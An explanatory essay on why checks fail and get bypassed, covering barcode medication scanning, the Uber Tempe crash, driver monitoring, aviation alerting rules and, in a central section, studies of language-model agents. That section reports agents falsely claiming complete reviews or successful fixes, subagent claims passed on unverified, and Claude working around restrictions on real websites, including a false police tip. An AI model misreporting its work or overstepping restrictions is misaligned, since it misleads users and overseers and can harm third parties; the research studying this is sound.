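
Some barcode labels were torn, smudged or crinkled, and others were hidden under a sticker reminding staff to scan them. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some computer carts would not fit into patients' rooms, so nurses left the carts in the corridor and could not see a warning that they had the wrong patient. Pharmacies sometimes sent two 20-milligram tablets when the system would accept only the barcode for one 40-milligram tablet. The nurse may then have the right medicine but no approved way to record it.

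Besides obstacles, another cause was that some nurses trusted the scanner so much that they stopped reading the label and the wristband themselves. Experiments have found this automation bias in other settings.

Koppel and colleagues found no malicious workarounds, and noted that some could be harmless or even help the patient. Giving an urgent medicine without stopping to scan it may be the right choice. They did not measure how many errors or injuries the workarounds caused, so their study cannot show which ones matter most. The nurses also knew that someone was watching them, which probably made them follow the rules more closely than usual.

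The barcode checks still caught many mistakes. In one year, staff at four of the hospitals responded to 23,828 mismatch alerts by changing what they were doing, such as switching the medicine or the patient. Not all of those mistakes would have hurt anyone, but abandoning the scanners would have removed this protection along with the frustrations.

The researchers recommended fixing the equipment and the workflow before blaming staff, because "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it". *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review of interviews and other qualitative research, still lists unusable barcodes and wristbands, inflexible systems and distractions among the main barriers.

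### When designers bypass the check

The people who build a system can also bypass its checks, perhaps for the same reasons as nurses and pilots. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, and an operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

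According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

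| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | Classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Software plans to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Software recognises an emergency and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
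| 0.02 | 39 mph | Operator turns the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the software held back hard braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber also meant the delay to give the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

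After the delay, Uber's software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Waiting is not always a mistake. Auto GCAS, which steers fighter jets away from the ground, also waits until the last moment to avoid unnecessary interventions, but it then manoeuvres hard.

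The delay probably contributed less to the woman's death than the software's failure to recognise the danger during the preceding 4.4 seconds, which lost far more time. The software also limited how quickly the brakes could build up force. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph under that limit, or at about 22 mph with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash.

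Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The reason was possible conflict between the two companies' systems, not false alarms. Their radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, but the NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

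Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 versions of how the woman might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, gave Volvo's result some independent support by recreating the crash with a dummy on a closed course. A standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

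Each decision left more to the operator. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, after giving the car a simpler touchscreen for recording events. On the night of the crash, a television programme was streaming on the operator's phone, and she was looking down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

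Uber returned to public roads that December with two people in each car. It had removed the delay, and the software could now brake hard even when braking would only reduce the force of a collision. Uber had also resolved the conflict with Volvo's safeguards by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command came first, so the safeguards could stay on.

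Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph before. A slower car has more time to identify an object before it must brake hard, so the result does not show that the original worry was unfounded.

### Checking whether the driver is watching

Uber's cars already had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. After the crash, the company installed a system that sounded a chime when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

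Many ordinary cars that can steer themselves also monitor the driver's attention, by detecting hands on the wheel or by tracking the eyes or head. These methods measure attention only indirectly. A driver can face the road while thinking about something else, and one who looks away briefly to check a mirror may be driving well.

The designer of such a check has to choose a threshold, as with the takeoff warning. Over nearly three minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down 23 times. A chime set to sound after three seconds of looking down would have gone off seven times, while one set to seven seconds would never have sounded, because the longest glance lasted 6.9 seconds.

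Even the three-second chime might have come too late for the operator's final glance, which began about six seconds before impact, because it would have sounded with only about three seconds left. The NTSB estimated that a driver had to be braking hard about two seconds before impact to stop in time. That would have given the operator roughly one second to look up, see the woman and brake. The earlier chimes could have helped more, by getting the operator to put the phone away or by alerting a supervisor.

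A shorter threshold would give more time, but the chime would also sound for more harmless glances. Drivers irritated by the chime would then have a reason to bypass it, as nurses do when a scanner fails to read. The supervisor's report makes bypassing less tempting, but only if someone reads it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's reviews of its recordings identified 18 operators who broke its phone rules. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's recordings before the crash.

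## Language-model agents that check their own work

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands or fill in web forms. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, repeating this until it stops and writes a report. People who hand over a task lasting hours rarely follow each step, so they rely on the report to judge whether the task was done.

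*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added instructions to create the tables and reported that this made sure they existed. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine that should have run the instructions had discarded all of them because each one began with a comment. Like the indicator light at Three Mile Island, the agent's report was based on the command, not its result.

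### Four ways to check a task

The check that takes the least effort is for the agent to reread its work. The agent has only its output and the record of its actions as evidence, and the model that made a mistake also has to detect it.

Running a test gives better evidence, because whether software works doesn't depend on what the agent has written about it. But a test can miss failures that occur only under conditions it doesn't include. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program it belonged to. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it should start normally. It hung immediately with the real program. An agent can also misread a test's output. One agent ran a code-checking tool, kept only the lines of output containing "Checked", and reported "All clean". Those lines showed only that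 the tool had run, and a later check found an error.

An agent can also check a screenshot, a web page or a camera image, which comes closer to sensing the actual state if the model interprets the image correctly and acts on it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) covers agents that act in an environment and must report when they have finished. Some reported success after making no progress, and the test could not distinguish agents that misjudged the situation from agents that reported success as their default way to stop. Others reached the goal without reporting it. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report success in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around.

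The last method is to have a second model check the first agent's work. If the second model sees only the agent's report, it can judge whether the report is plausible but not whether it is true. It can compare the report with the record of commands and results if it is given that record too.

### How often agents report unfinished work as done

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five file-review jobs, such as checking a billing service for security flaws. The files for each job were short enough for the models to handle all at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. The researchers also planted defects in the files to see what the agents missed.

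| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Users see the agent's report but not its run. Of the 988 reports that disclosed no gap, 622 (63%) came from incomplete reviews. The false claims took away the user's reason to look further, but they did not cause the missed defects, since the agents that admitted a gap missed the most.

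These rates probably overstate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday work, because Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to be demanding after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce it. Yang and colleagues give a better idea of ordinary use. They sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents, and 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. Some of these errors are minor. In one case from a separate part of the study, an agent that had added four items to a list of six reported a total of 14.

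That part of the study examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. More than two-thirds overstated what the work had achieved. In half the cases, sorting out the problem took more than 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The sample leaves out every false claim that nobody noticed, and those could have caused more trouble.

It is less certain why agents do this. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards work that looks finished, because graders often cannot tell whether it is. An agent would still do the work it reports on an easy task, but on a long one, doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed similar grading for false claims by an earlier model, o3, and responded by rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The later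 GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

### Self-review with and without outside evidence

In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues asked language models to review and correct their own answers to reasoning problems. Without outside feedback, the models' accuracy generally fell, because they changed some right answers to wrong ones. Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had used the correct answers to tell the model when to stop revising, so the model retried only wrong answers and its accuracy could hardly fall.

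The models in that study worked only with text. Agents can now get feedback by running a program or querying a database, and many models reason at length before they answer. Longer reasoning does not seem to prevent false reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight families of models. In a typical false report, the model told a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. A model built to reason at length had the highest rate of such reports, making them in 79% of its failures. Its reasoning justified the claim of success without verifying it.

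Advani also studied agents that operated personal apps such as email and payments. One design had the model reflect on its code. Agents with this design falsely reported success in 74.9% of the failures where they gave a verdict, compared with 77.3% for a design without that step. The agents used older models such as GPT-4o.

Evidence from another party may help much more. In the airline and retail conversations, 45% and 47% of failures ended in a false report of success. In the telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, only 3% did. Most of the failing telecom agents said that they had not solved the problem. The tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the customer's checks caused the gap. Testing this would require giving the same agents the same tasks with and without those checks.

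Reporting false success claims as a percentage of failures also makes the problem look larger than it would to a customer, who hears a claim without knowing whether the task failed. If every successful agent announced its success, about 7% of the success claims in Advani's customer-service data were false, with rates of about 11% for airlines, 12% for retail and 0.4% for telecom.

Outside feedback helps only if the agent uses it. In Smyth and colleagues' review jobs, the agents already had a record of which files they had opened when they wrote their reports.

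### Asking a second model

Advani tested five models as judges of whether an agent had completed its task. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 on customer-service conversations under any of five sets of instructions, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of completion.

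A simple statistical program that looked only at words and word pairs learned from labelled examples which phrases tend to accompany a false success. It scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Because phrasing is only an indirect sign of a false success, the program might need new examples whenever a developer changed how their agents write.

Newer models do better when they check specific claims against the record of an agent's work. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an agent's report and that record, and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. They then built FaithDetector, which uses the same model but tells it to look for the kinds of error they had catalogued.

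| | Simple request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 59.7% | 87.0% |
| Alarms that were correct | 78.8% | 90.9% |

The published rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in the test were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 60 of them, and the simple request missed about 190. Some of the remaining false alarms came from strictness. For example, FaithDetector rejected a claim that an installation had created a file, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, even though that installation normally creates it.

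These results are not directly comparable with Advani's. His judges were older models, and they had to decide whether a task had succeeded. That is harder than comparing a claim with a record, because a record of the conversation may not show whether the task succeeded.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model is a weaker check if it makes the same mistakes as the first, which is a common-cause failure. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. If 15 models were independent and each was right only 70% of the time, their majority would be right about 95% of the time.

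*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, whereas among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the errors of *n* forecasters have the same variance and correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies that variance by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With three forecasters, averaging reduces the variance by only 15% at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% at 0.2 and 67% at zero.

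The forecasting figure somewhat overstates how much the models share mistakes. If two well-informed forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, they have the same error, even though both may have reasoned well. Multiple-choice questions with known answers avoid this problem.

A better model used as the checker may still make some of the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models that were accurate, came from the same developer or shared an underlying design. A more accurate checker makes fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them may coincide with the agent's.

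### Teams of agents

Developers also divide large tasks among several agents, which could then catch one another's errors. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared such teams with single agents using the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions called for catching at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because catching that many cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up to lower the cost.

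In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. The teams were less likely to test the complete program, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they discovered it.

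Srinivasan and colleagues then adjusted the comparison for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and attempted a fix. The single agents' average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. This suggests but does not prove that the missing checks explain most of the gap. The researchers did not randomly assign agents to test or not, and the model that classified the agents' behaviour had been told how each program performed.

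Mutual critique did not reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. They repeated all three with instructions to test the safety of the whole system, but the gap remained. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, although results were uneven for two of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

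The specification seems to have worked differently from the lead. It raised the share of cases caught without making the agents test more, probably by making them more cautious. A program can catch more cases just by treating more patients, so a better safety score does not always mean better checking.

On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the gap between teams and single agents was only 3 to 17 points. Missing checks clearly explained part of the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one. Testing only the recommender would have given a developer little warning about the sepsis program.

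The teams' behaviour resembles social loafing among people, but the cause may be different. Each coding agent's assignment covered one part of the program, and developers train agents to follow instructions closely. No coder's assignment included testing the whole program until the manager named a safety lead.

Delegation can also hide gaps from the agent that writes the final report. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to hand parts of the review to subagents or prohibited them from doing so. The agents that delegated more often read every file. But when they left files unread, they failed to disclose this in their reports in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

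### Two kinds of incident

In one conversation that Yang and colleagues studied, the agent sent off a fix to software already in use and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". It relied on a real health check that had passed, but the result named an older version of the software. Later checks found the old version still running and the new one not yet started. The green flags on the Cambrian line also accurately described an earlier state.

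In the other kind of incident, an agent reaches a restriction and does not stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, dated 9 October 2026, described cases in which its model Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form. In most of them, the model could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but it was judging its own product and only the cases identified so far.

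According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), a Claude model was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. In July it filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic more than 11 weeks later. A check that the form had gone through would have reported success, but the agent needed to check whether it should submit the form at all.

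Agents can also misjudge whether they are in a test. An agent that mistakes a real website for a practice copy may take actions it would otherwise avoid. In an assessment of separate cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was operating on the real internet.

Developers now test for some of these behaviours before release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists evaluations of whether a model bypasses explicit restrictions and whether it hides obstacles that kept it from finishing a task. Such tests don't always predict how a model behaves in use. In one OpenAI study, models that often tried to work out what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

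### How far the comparison with older automation goes

The distinction between a command and its result also applies to agents, as does the problem of shared faults. But an engineer can trace the wire from an indicator light to a particular switch or sensor, while the word "done" in an agent's report has no fixed connection to any check. An agent may write it after a thorough test in one report and after no test in the next, so the word alone doesn't show whether the work was checked.

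An agent's failure rate on one job is also harder to apply to another. The calculation of how long a failed takeoff warning goes unnoticed assumed a steady failure rate, which is reasonable for a relay that does the same thing on every flight. An agent's rate of false reports changes with the task, as Smyth and colleagues found across five jobs.

In hospitals and cockpits, the operators worked around the checks. With language-model agents, the same agent that does the work and reports on it can also find a way around the restriction meant to stop it.

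Agents are easier to check than crews in one respect. An agent's software can record every command and result, whereas investigators often cannot establish what a crew looked at. Another program can then compare the agent's report with the record before anyone relies on the report. The record still has to contain the right evidence. If the agent never looked at the production system, the record can show that its claim lacks support but not whether the claim is false.

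### How aviation regulators would assure machine learning

Aviation regulators are deciding what evidence they will accept for systems that learn from data. Engineers can trace conventional flight software from each requirement to the code that carries it out, but they cannot do this for a trained model because its behaviour comes from its training data.

In 2025 the European aviation regulator, EASA, proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal aims to maintain the current level of safety. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it covers AI that assists people and AI that collaborates with them, and addresses human factors and ethics as well as technical assurance. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the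 framework to particular areas of aviation.

The work builds on EASA's concept paper giving guidance on machine learning. Learning assurance takes the place of tracing code in this guidance. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test the trained model on data kept separate from its training. In service, a monitor checks that the inputs stay within the defined conditions and alerts the user if they do not. In September 2026, EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities about a proposed third issue of the paper.

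This approach suits a system with a narrow job. For a camera that recognises runways, developers can list the relevant ranges of light, weather, distance and angle, and a monitor can detect when conditions fall outside them. The monitor would still miss wrong answers within those ranges, so the developers also need evidence of how often the model makes such errors.

A general-purpose agent accepts almost any text or file, so nobody can list its operating conditions in the same way. Unusual inputs are also not the main problem. The plugin that hung and the fix that had not reached production both came from routine requests, and a monitor that checked only for unfamiliar inputs would probably have flagged neither.

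## How to design a check people can rely on

Researchers, accident investigators and regulators broadly agree on how to design a self-check, but the support for their recommendations varies. Some are based on experiments or field data (records from ordinary operation). Others are based on expert judgement or accident inference (the argument that a different design would have prevented a particular accident).

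| Recommendation | Main support | Weakness of that support |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the actual state | Accident inference | Nobody has counted the accidents that better sensors prevented |
| Keep the check independent | Accident inference, software experiments | The degree of independence is hard to measure |
| Make a dead check visible | Accident inference, arithmetic on test intervals | Few field data on how often checks are dead |
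| Show the evidence behind the verdict | Experiments | Mixed results, mostly from students |
| Keep nuisance alarms rare | Experiments, field data | Some studies found little harm from false alarms |
| Make overrides easy to see, recorded and temporary | Accident inference, expert judgement | Hardly any trials compare types of override |
| Keep the operator involved in the items that matter most | Expert judgement, small experiments | Effect on accidents unknown |

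The first three recommendations mainly concern equipment, so they need less experimental support. For example, no trial is needed to establish that a light wired to a command won't show that a valve is stuck. The other four depend on how people react, which is harder to predict. Adding the word "Verify" to an aid's instructions made no measurable difference to Skitka's students, even though it seems a sensible change.

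The recommendations can also conflict. A monitor that detects when a check has stopped working can raise its own false alarms, and a sensor that confirms a step gives the operator less reason to look.

### Training people on failures

People seem to learn more from seeing an aid fail than from hearing that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended a repair. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

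In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, only 22% of the first group overlooked it, so experiencing one miss had worked better than being warned. In a cockpit, the first miss could cause an accident, which is a good reason to include one in training.

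The training did not help when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students followed it, with almost equal numbers from each group. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory had used wrong diagnoses in training instead. According to Bahner and colleagues, those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but watched the system no more closely when there was no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust only the function they saw fail, so training should include both silent failures and wrong messages. The later experiment had only 23 students, so a small benefit beyond the function that failed in training could have gone unnoticed.

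In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students on a similar simulation. Half of them saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of this group followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others. Only 11 students made this error, so the estimate is rough. By an exact test on the published counts, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 5% of the time.

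In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure were more cautious but not significantly slower. They looked at 97% of the data needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. But neither experiment measured how long the effect lasts. Both tested people on the day they saw the aid fail, whereas airline crews may go months between training sessions.

### Making people accountable

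Another possible remedy is to hold people accountable for their performance. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect. The pilots may already have felt responsible, which would leave less room for improvement.

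BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which participants chose job candidates with help from an AI. Emphasising that the final decision was theirs also failed to improve their choices. They chose suitable candidates more often when they knew about the AI's error rates and biases. Ratings on several factors helped more than a single overall score, perhaps because people have nothing to compare a single score with.

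Accountability may work better when people expect someone to look at their individual results. In Cymek's experiments, people who shared a monitoring task stopped loafing when they expected feedback on their own performance. An employer could record who checked what and discuss the results with each person. But punishing people based on the record could backfire, because a nurse who fears a bad score has a reason to scan a copy of the patient's barcode.

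### Alarms that state their confidence

Even one false alarm may make people slower to respond. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received at least one false warning moved over more slowly for a later emergency vehicle than drivers who had received only true ones. A second false alarm made no further difference. However, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored warnings whether the system's reliability was high or low, and cites simulator studies in which compliance was similar at different false-alarm rates.

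Designers who cannot eliminate false alarms can show how likely each alarm is to be true. A likelihood alarm does this by adding at least one level between the "off" and "on" of a binary alarm, such as amber for a possible fault, with red kept for a probable one. A middle level brought no general benefit in Wickens and Colcombe's traffic experiments, but later studies had better results.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 students two jobs in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders while an automated system inspected 100 containers, about 30 of them faulty. The system raised 68 alerts. After each one, the students had five seconds to decide whether to have the container repaired, and the alert was their only information about it.

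The published averages allow an estimate of how many of their decisions were wrong:

| Type of alarm | Alerts answered, out of 68 | Unnecessary repairs | Faulty containers ignored despite an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: green or red | 38 | about 22 | about 13 |
| Three levels: green, yellow or red | 28 | about 10 | about 12 |
| Four levels: green, yellow, amber or red | 29 | about 9 | about 9 |

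The likelihood alarms significantly reduced unnecessary repairs but not missed faults, which are usually the more dangerous mistake. Students with the four-level alarm answered only one of its 34 yellow warnings. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that these students may have treated yellow as green, which would make the alarm work like a binary one with a higher threshold. If so, a designer might get the same benefit by raising the threshold of an ordinary alarm.

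Likelihood alarms look more useful when people can verify them. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that access to the underlying data improved decisions about alerts from both binary and likelihood alarms. People who could check the data did worse on their other task with the binary alarm but not with the likelihood alarm, presumably because the likelihood alarm helped them decide which alerts were worth checking. Combining a likelihood alarm with access to the data gave the best results.

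Confidence information has also helped professional pilots. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave some pilots a continually updated display of an aid's confidence in its advice about ice on the aircraft. These pilots had fewer ice-related stalls in the simulator and were more likely to reverse a wrong response than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability.

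An aid that expresses doubt can make people less accurate when it is usually right. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) asked 18 students to look for forbidden items in baggage images, using an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. When the 90% aid gave binary messages, students were about 11% better than the aid alone at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. When it gave graded messages, some of which expressed doubt, they were about 27% worse than the aid alone. Perhaps the doubtful messages encouraged students to overrule correct advice. However, only six students used each version of the aid, and Zhou excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, even though the experiment was partly meant to test whether people outperformed it.

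A system can report uncertainty only if it can detect it. On the flight from Perpignan, two frozen vanes agreed, so a confidence display based on agreement between sensors would have rated the wrong angle as more reliable.

### Making the operator confirm each item

Designers disagree about whether operators should have to acknowledge every item a computer has checked. Supporters argue that acknowledging each item keeps operators' attention on the task. In the NASA checklist experiment, pilots glanced at their colleague's screen most often when the colleague had to touch every line. Opponents expect operators to end up touching each line by reflex, as doctors do when they click through drug alerts.

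The Berlin simulations give opponents some support. Bahner and colleagues' students had to click an icon to confirm that they were aware of each alarm, and most still followed the wrong diagnosis. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first opened every reading they needed to reject it, but four of those five seemed not to have properly taken in what they saw. These results show that clicking does not guarantee attention, but they don't show that it is useless, because neither experiment compared clicking with not clicking.

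How an operator has to confirm each item probably affects how many errors a check catches. A pilot can tap "OK" without looking at anything, but has to look at the flap gauge to read out its angle, unless the screen already shows the expected answer. Reading out a value takes longer, so it makes sense to reserve it for the few items where a mistake could be fatal and for those that no sensor can check. A fair test would randomly assign crews to no confirmation, a tap or a reading, plant errors in the checklist and count how many each group caught.

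Nicholls and Leathley advised against giving pilots an unfamiliar way of working under high stress, so routine and emergency checklists should operate similarly. The drawback is that crews who have learned to tap through a routine list without looking may do the same in an emergency.

### Auto GCAS: a check that acts by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a successful check that works without the operator's attention. It stops fighter jets from flying into the ground when nothing is wrong with the aircraft. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

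The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the aircraft has almost no room left to recover, the system rolls it upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

Its designers set three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. They would have good reason to switch off a system that kept pulling them away from the ground, and it could not save them while it was off. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command responsible for fighter units, states that the system should activate only when needed to prevent a collision.

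Waiting until the last moment also avoids the need to guess what the pilot intends, which is a problem for landing gear horns and takeoff warnings. By the time Auto GCAS acts, a pilot who had seen the ground would normally have pulled up already, so the lack of a reaction is evidence that the pilot needs help. But waiting makes the manoeuvre violent and leaves very little margin for an error in the map or the predicted path.

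The system acts without asking permission, because a distracted or unconscious pilot could not give it. According to Defence Blog, the pilot can override it. A system that acts unless the pilot objects suits emergencies in which the pilot may be unable to respond.

Published counts of the pilots saved by Auto GCAS differ slightly. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, and its *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Both counts are undated, so the difference may only mean that one is older.

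An activation of the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) counts as a save only if someone judges that the pilot would not have recovered unaided. That judgment is easiest when the pilot was unconscious, as in two F-16 flights over Nevada, about six months apart, that Popular Science describes. Save counts include successes, which accident files do not, but they omit unnecessary activations and the crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of ground collisions, but save counts alone cannot confirm that figure.

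Other fields can copy the attention to nuisance activations more easily than they can copy the automatic response. Pulling up is nearly always right for a fighter jet about to hit the ground, but a hospital computer has no equally safe response to a suspicious prescription, because withholding a medicine can also kill the patient.

### What the rules require of alerts

Rules for airliners already include several of the recommendations. The US rule on crew alerting, section 25.1322, and its European counterpart define three levels of alert:

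- A warning requires the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response.
- A caution requires immediate awareness and a later response.
- An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response.

Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Crews must also be able to understand alerts when several occur at once.

Manufacturers must design alerts to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alarms. If a faulty alert interferes with flying, the crew must have a way to suppress it that they cannot operate by accident or out of habit. The aircraft must then clearly show that the alert is off. The FAA had reached similar conclusions about landing gear horns.

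The rules do not settle how much authority pilots should have. Airbus's flight computers normally prevent pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing has generally let pilots exceed them by using more force on the controls. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the two approaches and concludes that each has its own risks and that both need clear, consistent communication with pilots.

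Manufacturers must also make assumptions about how pilots will respond to a failure. If the safety analysis assumes that the crew will quickly recognise and correct a fault, the fault counts as less severe. The rules then allow it to happen more often, so the manufacturer may need less redundancy. An optimistic assumption about pilots can therefore lead to a weaker design.

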